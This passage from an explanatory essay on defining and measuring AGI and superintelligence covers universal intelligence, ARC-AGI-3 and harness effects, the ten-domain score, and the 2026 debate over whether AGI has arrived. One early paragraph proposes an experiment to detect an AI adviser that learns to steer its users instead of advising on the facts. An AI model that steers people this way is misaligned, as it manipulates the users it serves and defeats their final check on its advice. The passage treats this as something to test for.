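Gwern's economic prediction has done best, but mainly in software, where tests catch many errors and people can undo most changes. Even there, a person often remains involved. The prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. Early language models got surprisingly far by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns. Developers have since added a lot of training by trial and error, as Gwern would have expected.

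Researchers could test the claim about intelligence by training two models with the same amount of computing. One would learn only from a fixed dataset, while the other could choose its own data and run experiments. The researchers would then question both models without giving either access to tools. If the second gave clearly better answers, acting would have made it a better adviser, and a company that wanted the best tool would have to train an agent first.

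The economic claim depends on what happens outside software. If hospitals and banks have reliable agents for years and still require a person to approve each important action, without losing business to rivals that skip this step, then tools can survive competition where mistakes are serious. If they drop the approvals one at a time, as programmers have, Gwern's prediction will hold much more widely.

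Karnofsky's claim about safety needs to be tested with a version of the contrary-driver experiment. Researchers could train some copies of an adviser on simulated users who follow its advice and others on users who do the opposite. If all the copies learned to give the same advice, that advice would depend on the facts and not on what people did with it. If the advice changed with the users, the adviser would be steering them, and leaving the last step to a person would protect that person much less than Karnofsky hoped.

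## Whether general intelligence can be measured

It is harder to observe whether a system is general than whether it carries out its own plans, because the possible tasks are unlimited and testers can try only a few. Testers must choose which tasks to count and how to combine the results, and those choices can make the same model look close to human level or far from it.

### Every possible environment

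Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing tasks by counting every one that a computer could pose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
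- μ is an environment, such as a game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
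- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment, and Υ(π) is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because the set of environments, E, is infinite, so they could not take a plain average. They gave simpler environments more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. For example, most people say that 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8, though a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58.

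Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 10 bits to describe and one that takes 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. An agent that collects half the reward in the simpler environment and none in the more complex one scores four times as high as an agent that collects all the reward in the more complex environment and none in the simpler one. For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and collects little reward anywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because nearly every environment has some regularity that such a program can use.

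Nobody can calculate this score for a real system. To find K(μ), a tester would have to show that no shorter program describes the environment, which means running the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem by giving more weight to environments a computer can run quickly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and a colleague accepted that the original was only a theoretical definition and looked for a version they could use on real agents.

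The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when comparing long programs. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can reverse the ranking. It describes an environment that gives no reward, forever, once an agent departs from some fixed routine, and a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. Even a stupid routine can then score close to the maximum, while AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the top score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum.

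A sensible choice of machine wouldn't answer the objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost the whole score depends on performance in environments of 100 bits or less. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed characters. The formula explains well why a champion at one game isn't generally intelligent, but we can't use it to determine whether a language model matches a person at the things people do.

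### Efficiency in learning

Legg and Hutter also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child can do less but learns very fast. They thought solving a hard problem immediately was a matter of experience, and that intelligence was closer to the ability to adapt quickly.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that skill itself is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He also rejected Legg and Hutter's universal scale, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised and that human tasks were the only range anyone could yet meaningfully assess.

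A fair test would therefore assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that one shape can be inside another. It would avoid words, and even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of this. A doctor who could no longer learn might still be very good at diagnosis. If we want to know what an AI can do today, its present skill matters as well as how it acquired that skill.

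The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has turned the idea into a series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest, a set of 135 small video games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a fairly good human tester. If the tester finishes a level in 10 moves and the AI takes 100, the AI's efficiency is one tenth, which the foundation squares to give a score of 1% for that level. In March 2026, the leading models all scored 0.5% or less.

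The foundation also reported that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An ordinary person might therefore not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a language model because testers would need to know how much relevant practice the model has had. The foundation believes that leading models had, in effect, practised for its two earlier tests. In its written reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' own scheme for matching numbers to colours, which the testers hadn't given it. The new private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but this can't control for years of training on other puzzles.

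The test also measures efficiency only by moves in the game, not by how much a model thinks between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. Astra therefore learned from less experience of each game than people did, but at a much higher price. Its highest-scoring run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

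### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a more conventional approach and gave AI the kinds of test that psychologists give people. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

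| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | understanding a document, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | keeping information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
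| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

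GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 overall, but both scored zero on storing long-term memories. In one test question, the model has to recall the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

Adding up the ten results is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and writing help bring its total to 57%, and readers can't tell from that total that it scored zero in one domain. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 would score 0%, even though the geometric mean of its other nine domains is 58%.

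Whether 57% or 0% is the fairer score depends on how far one ability can make up for another. Someone who calculates slowly may manage well by knowing a lot, so a geometric mean can penalize slow calculation too heavily. But someone who can't form new memories will struggle in most jobs, however well they reason, and simple addition gives that weakness too little weight.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to avoid picking one rule for combining scores. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 it gives the arithmetic mean, at p = 0 the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. The final score averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1.

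| Way of combining the domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

Fourati used a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58% instead of 57%. A single zero score makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced the zero with a tiny positive number and got 16%. The result depends heavily on that number. With the ten scores in the first table, replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while using 1% of full marks gives about 39%. The tests are too coarse to distinguish an ability level of one millionth of full marks from one of 1%.

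The boundaries between domains matter just as much. If storage and retrieval counted as a single memory domain, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, instead of 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval. The geometric mean of the resulting nine domains would then be 54%, even though the model's memory would be no better.

Fourati supported his stricter figure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series. But percentages from unrelated tests don't share a scale, so a rough match between two of them is weak evidence.

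With any of these averages, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain, because no domain can score above full marks to make up for a shortfall in another. The choice of average affects only how far away AGI appears to be.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page in August 2026, so there is no comparable published total for Astra or its rivals. Fourati applied his method to some 2025 models' results on 17 ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of about 72%. None of those benchmarks tests whether a model retains what it learned in an earlier session, and Fourati accepts that no way of averaging can reveal a weakness that wasn't tested.

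### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought existing tests covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. In March 2026 they proposed a three-step protocol covering ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

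1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. They present the ten results as a profile and do not add them up.

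A zero for memory stays visible in a profile. But someone still has to choose a rule for turning the profile into a yes or no answer about whether the system is an AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe one possible landmark, a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties.

That standard is higher than it sounds, because most people would not meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but it could reach half only if the same people were in the top half on every faculty.

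The protocol also requires averaging, because testers must combine results from several tasks into a score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave processing speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. The profiles in the DeepMind paper describe hypothetical systems. To produce a full profile of a real system, researchers need better tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also need evidence about how a low score in each faculty affects practical work.

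### Whether the score belongs to the model or the system

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

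| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Its worst score with the adapter was still well above 62.7%, so the choice of harness affected the results more than the reasoning setting did.

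OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

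The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launching the test, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the other public games. In one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with specially designed harnesses partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who build them.

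The provider adapter, by contrast, preserves the model's own thoughts without adding anyone's advice about the games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody regards that as outside help. The 99.9% figure is therefore more informative for a comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, though even its score depends partly on the notes it allows. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The distinction still matters for newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to score 100%.

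Other additions make the comparison with people less fair. In a third setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements, while the human testers had no such tools. Burnell and colleagues would give both sides the same tools, which would make the comparison fairer but might change what it measures. For example, a history test becomes a test of searching if everyone can use the internet.

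ARC Prize does not treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The results are good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar rules quickly within those limits, but not that it could learn a new job over several months.

### Jagged abilities and a single threshold

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's puzzle games. The gap was partly a result of the harness, but it also reflected uneven abilities. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

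Related tests can also give very different results. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, and 5.81% on a related test that uses interactive games. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the puzzles and 30.2% on the games. By November, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 90% on the puzzles and above 97% on the games.

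A gap can evidently close within months. Test designers then look for another, since the ARC series exists to find things that people can do and AI can't. This makes AI's abilities look more jagged than a random sample of tasks would, although the weaknesses it finds are real. Astra scored much higher in mathematics than in office automation, which suggests that large differences remain outside these games. AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some proposed components of general intelligence, and that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, so it should not count towards Astra's profile.

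A system with such a jagged profile may cross a threshold for AGI based on its average ability years before it crosses one based on its weakest. By the time its last ability reaches the human level, many of the others will probably be far beyond it. The first system to cross the second threshold would then be much more capable than a person overall, and there might never be an AI roughly equal to a person in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues' total can't reflect abilities beyond the human level, because it gives no credit above full marks. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a model that settles famous open problems could score no higher in that subject.

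A threshold makes more sense for a particular job, because the job determines which abilities matter. The online shop's programmer needs a system that can understand her code, keep track of a long repair and recognise when a fix has failed. It doesn't need to keep a rhythm, although the ten-domain test gives marks for that. She could set a minimum for each ability she needs and test the system with the harness she intends to use. A system that met all her minimums would be good enough for the repair, whatever its total score on the ten-domain test.

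## Whether AGI has already arrived

Several prominent people said during 2026 that AGI had arrived, despite AI's uneven abilities. The dispute that followed is a fair test of whether AGI is a real stage, because if it is, well-informed people should be able to recognise a system that has reached it.

### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful case that AGI has already arrived. Four UC San Diego academics, in fields from philosophy to computer science, wrote the article at *Nature*'s invitation. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim earlier, predicting that people would one day see the language models of its time as the first AGIs, much as they now see the 1945 ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

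The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This takes breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them.
2. It does not take perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person has either. Nor does a system have to think as people do or surpass them.
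3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
5. The leading language models perform broadly and deeply enough that we would credit a person who did the same.
6. So these models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues used three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a Turing test at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the real people as human. The middle tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues thought that models had reached the lower two tiers, and that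 it would be unfair to demand the third when so few people reach it.

They also answered a long list of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. They argued that a language model can be intelligent even if it acts only when asked, just as the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. They also argued that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They accepted that models state falsehoods confidently, but replied that people with false memories do too. They also accepted that models need far more data than a child does, but argued that slower learning doesn't make the resulting ability weaker, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

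The chess example is a good answer if intelligence means present ability, but not if it means efficiency in learning, as François Chollet defines it. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story raised a problem with the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, yet they accuse anyone who asks for motor skills of bias towards people. They could fix this by limiting their claim to tasks that need no body, which would still cover a great deal of human work.

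### Benchmarks, pigeons and look-up tables

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded their short response in Nature into *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI used to require robust and flexible competence in new circumstances, and that Chen and colleagues changed its meaning. Some early definitions did require this, including Legg and Hutter's, but Mark Gubrud's, the earliest known, required only that a system be able to do the work.

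Their complaint about evidence is stronger. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on similar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but gave unstable answers after minor changes to the questions. Both results are reasons to doubt that a high score shows medical competence.

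They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident rating, even when the evidence was labelled uncertain in the input.

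This study is good evidence against the models it tested, but it doesn't show that behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. The researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour, in cases where a careful judge would hesitate. Their result is a reason to choose harder cases, which Chen and colleagues could accept.

Later results have weakened other parts of the reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, partly because such problems can stay open through obscurity. But in September OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous. GPT-6 Astra has also learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most human testers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues still have a point that people usually choose the task and correct the result.

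The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, accepted that behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person, but denied that the same behaviour is enough in a present-day computer. If a machine had a table containing a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation, it could pass any test Turing had in mind just by looking up its replies. But the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table, so intelligence cannot simply be a matter of producing the right outputs.

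Maudlin then argued that treating people and machines differently isn't bias. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she knew that skilled people had spent years making convincing fakes, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours, and that engineers built language models to produce text like ours. When asked whether any level of performance could persuade him, he said output alone could not.

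The table shows that intelligence and behaviour are different things, but it is much less useful for explaining what a real model does. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem must be doing something other than looking up the answer, because nobody could have written it down in advance. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

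Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. The letter argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, but we know that language models work by predicting text, so we can explain their behaviour without crediting them with understanding. By this reasoning, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The argument also overstates what we know, since knowing that a model predicts text does little to explain how it finds a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that we have built highly capable systems and "do not understand why we were successful".

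### What Brockman and Huang said

On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had been less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. His inability to say which model suggests that the crossing is hard to notice.

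Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus accused him of offering "no evidence and no definitions". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had supplied the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's launch posts didn't use the term AGI, and Brockman defined it using the company's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans.

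In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had already declared AGI twice before September. Nobody has yet shown that Astra can build such a company.

Roytburg also spoke to the economist Basil Halperin, who would look for signs of AGI in interest rates. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 5% or 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Halperin cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have tended to fall slightly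 around major model releases. This is evidence about what investors expect from the economy, and a system could meet the definition in Nature but change growth very little, at least for some years.

### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and many gaps in the evidence. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the only results it could cite were from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test tests whether a system can create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

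Other tests on its list need more than a chat window. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra can't attempt without a robot. The Employment Test asks whether a machine can do people's paid jobs. Astra's result on AutomationBench, which tests office automation, is relevant, but it doesn't represent the full range of the world's jobs. With tools, Astra also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Most people would score far lower, so the result is better evidence that the exam is hard than that Astra falls short of people.

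Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have proposed ten varied tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks Roytburg cites include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Almost no well-educated adult could write such a screenplay, and Forrester similarly objects that several items on the list look more like superintelligence. Passing would show impressive generality, but a system might fail and still match most people.

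### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence does not require autonomy, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues want goal-directed behaviour, and OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous systems". Commentators also compare AI with different people. Todd isn't much interested in whether a model beats a randomly chosen person, because employers hire specialists. Early in 2026 he checked four prominent definitions and thought AI met none of them, though he and Chen agree on much of what the models can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the Nature article, criticises it for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which brings science-fiction robots to mind. The reply concludes that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and not in another.

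People who share a definition can still disagree about what the evidence shows, such as whether good scores carry over to unfamiliar work or how much supervision a model needs. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. People will disagree about whether that counts as a success, though more tests of the same kind could bring them closer.

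Further tests would not resolve disagreements about what intelligence is. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, which Maudlin would not accept. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that would produce it. On that view, no benchmark score could count as evidence of AGI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions whether general intelligence is a single capacity. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. If that is right, no single quantity could reach the human level on a particular date.

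### Scoring one claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a way to judge whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle such disputes. The method rates a definition low, partial or high on each of five criteria, with no total score, and includes a separate audit of who controls the definition. The Nature article's definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, gets mixed ratings.

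| Criterion | Question | Result for the Nature definition |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent judges agree on whether a system had passed? | Partial: they can measure any given task, but nobody has fixed the tasks or said what share is "almost all" |
| Generality | Does it require a range of domains fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions? | Partial: it asks for breadth, but whoever makes the claim can choose the examples |
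| Autonomy | Does it say whether the system must act on its own? | High: it says that autonomy is unnecessary |
| Comparison | Does it say which people to compare the system with? | Partial: the tiers mention ordinary people and experts, without saying which group decides the matter |
| Stability | Will the standard mean the same thing in later years? | Low: it has no fixed version and no rule for changing it |
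| Governance (not rated) | Who wrote it, who benefits, and who certifies or revises it? | Four academics wrote it; no outside body certifies or revises it |

These ratings mean that a sceptic and a believer could apply the definition to the same model in good faith and get different answers, though the claim could still be true. According to the framework, a system can't pass a definition that no system could fail. Huang's post contains no definition, so the five criteria can't be applied to it, but the audit would still record that he has a stake in the answer.

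The framework's worked example is the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain test and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One researcher did all the scoring, so others might rate some definitions differently.

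### A test that both sides could sign

To get an answer that evidence could settle, the two sides would have to ask something narrower. They might ask whether a particular system can do computer-based work as well as the typical person employed to do it, with no more help than a new colleague would get. They could then agree on the procedure before anyone saw a result:

1. An independent body draws 200 tasks at random from a published list of occupations. Some take an hour and others several weeks. It keeps them private until the test.
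2. The developer names the model and the harness, and cannot change either for particular tasks.
3. People who work in each occupation do the same tasks with the same tools. Experts grade all the results without knowing who or what produced them.
4. In some tasks the testers withhold a file or change a requirement halfway through. Others have no good answer, and a system gets credit for saying so.
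5. Both sides sign a pass mark, such as matching the median worker on 90% of tasks and on at least half the tasks in every group of occupations.

The surprise tasks would address the complaint that models do well only on familiar questions, and the long tasks would show whether they can manage a project. Because of sampling error, a system that scored exactly 90% on 200 tasks might have a true success rate anywhere from about 86% to 94%, so the two sides would also need to agree on how to treat a narrow pass.

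Todd and Chen could both learn from the result. Chollet would want a further test that controlled for how much the system had practiced. Maudlin could still deny that a system that passed was intelligent, but he would have to agree that it could do the work.

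## What would count as superintelligence

A system that passed such a test could do an ordinary employee's work, which falls far short of superintelligence. All definitions of superintelligence require AI to surpass humans, but they differ on which humans and by how much.

### Whom it has to beat

Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an AI to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind is hiring a post AGI research scientist* defines superintelligence as journalists often do, as AI that is smarter than the smartest human in all domains. "The smartest human" could mean one remarkable person or the best person in each field, and the second standard is much harder to meet. An AI that outperformed 99% of specialists in every field would beat any single genius at almost everything, but the best surgeons would still be better at surgery.

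Morris and colleagues at DeepMind avoid this ambiguity in their levels of AGI by reserving the top level for a system that outperforms everyone at most tasks. They don't say by how much, so a system that was only slightly better than the best person at each of those tasks would meet their definition but not Bostrom's.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), sets a much higher bar. It treats AGI as a system "roughly as intelligent as a single human", meaning that it reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks. An ASI "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. A system that only matched experts on all tasks would fall between the two.

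They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work in one year. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people would not improve its results. This resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred comparison between AI working alone and people using AI. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition partly because its name is misleading, since people would still have to direct even a very powerful system towards results they found worthwhile.

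### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do about 27 years of human thinking in a day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, just as people can prove theorems about prime numbers that chimpanzees couldn't, however many of them tried and however long they had.

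The three forms suit different problems. Ten thousand ordinary chemists can test ten thousand compounds at once, but they can't divide up a proof in which each line depends on the one before. A fast mind could write that proof if a person could write it given enough time. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could in time build the other two.

Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded organisations because they are not intellects, so applying it to the online shop's team of agents meant deciding whether the team was an intellect or an organisation. Genewein and colleagues avoid that decision by allowing a single ASI to be a collective of millions of running copies, and by setting a capability threshold high enough to exclude existing organisations.

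They also list advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. Software can take in and process information faster, hold more in working memory and move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it exactly, including what it has learned, and the copies can share their later experience. These advantages mostly make systems faster and more numerous. It is harder to predict whether more computing power will also keep improving the quality of a system's thinking.

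### The theoretical upper bound

Genewein and colleagues put AGI and ASI on one continuum, based on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score. At the top is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which would get the highest possible score. It would work like this:

1. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer could simulate and treats each as a hypothesis about the world. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
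2. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well.
3. It calculates the reward it can expect from each possible course of action, averaged over the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one.
4. It observes what happens and repeats the process.

AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore. Suppose it has 100 pulls on a machine with two levers. Lever A always pays 60 cents. Lever B either pays $1 every time or never pays, and AIXI considers these equally likely. If it had only one pull, it would choose A, because B is worth 50 cents on average. With 100 pulls, choosing A every time earns $60. Trying B once and then using the better lever for the other 99 pulls earns $100 half the time and $59.40 otherwise, an average of $79.70. AIXI would therefore try B first.

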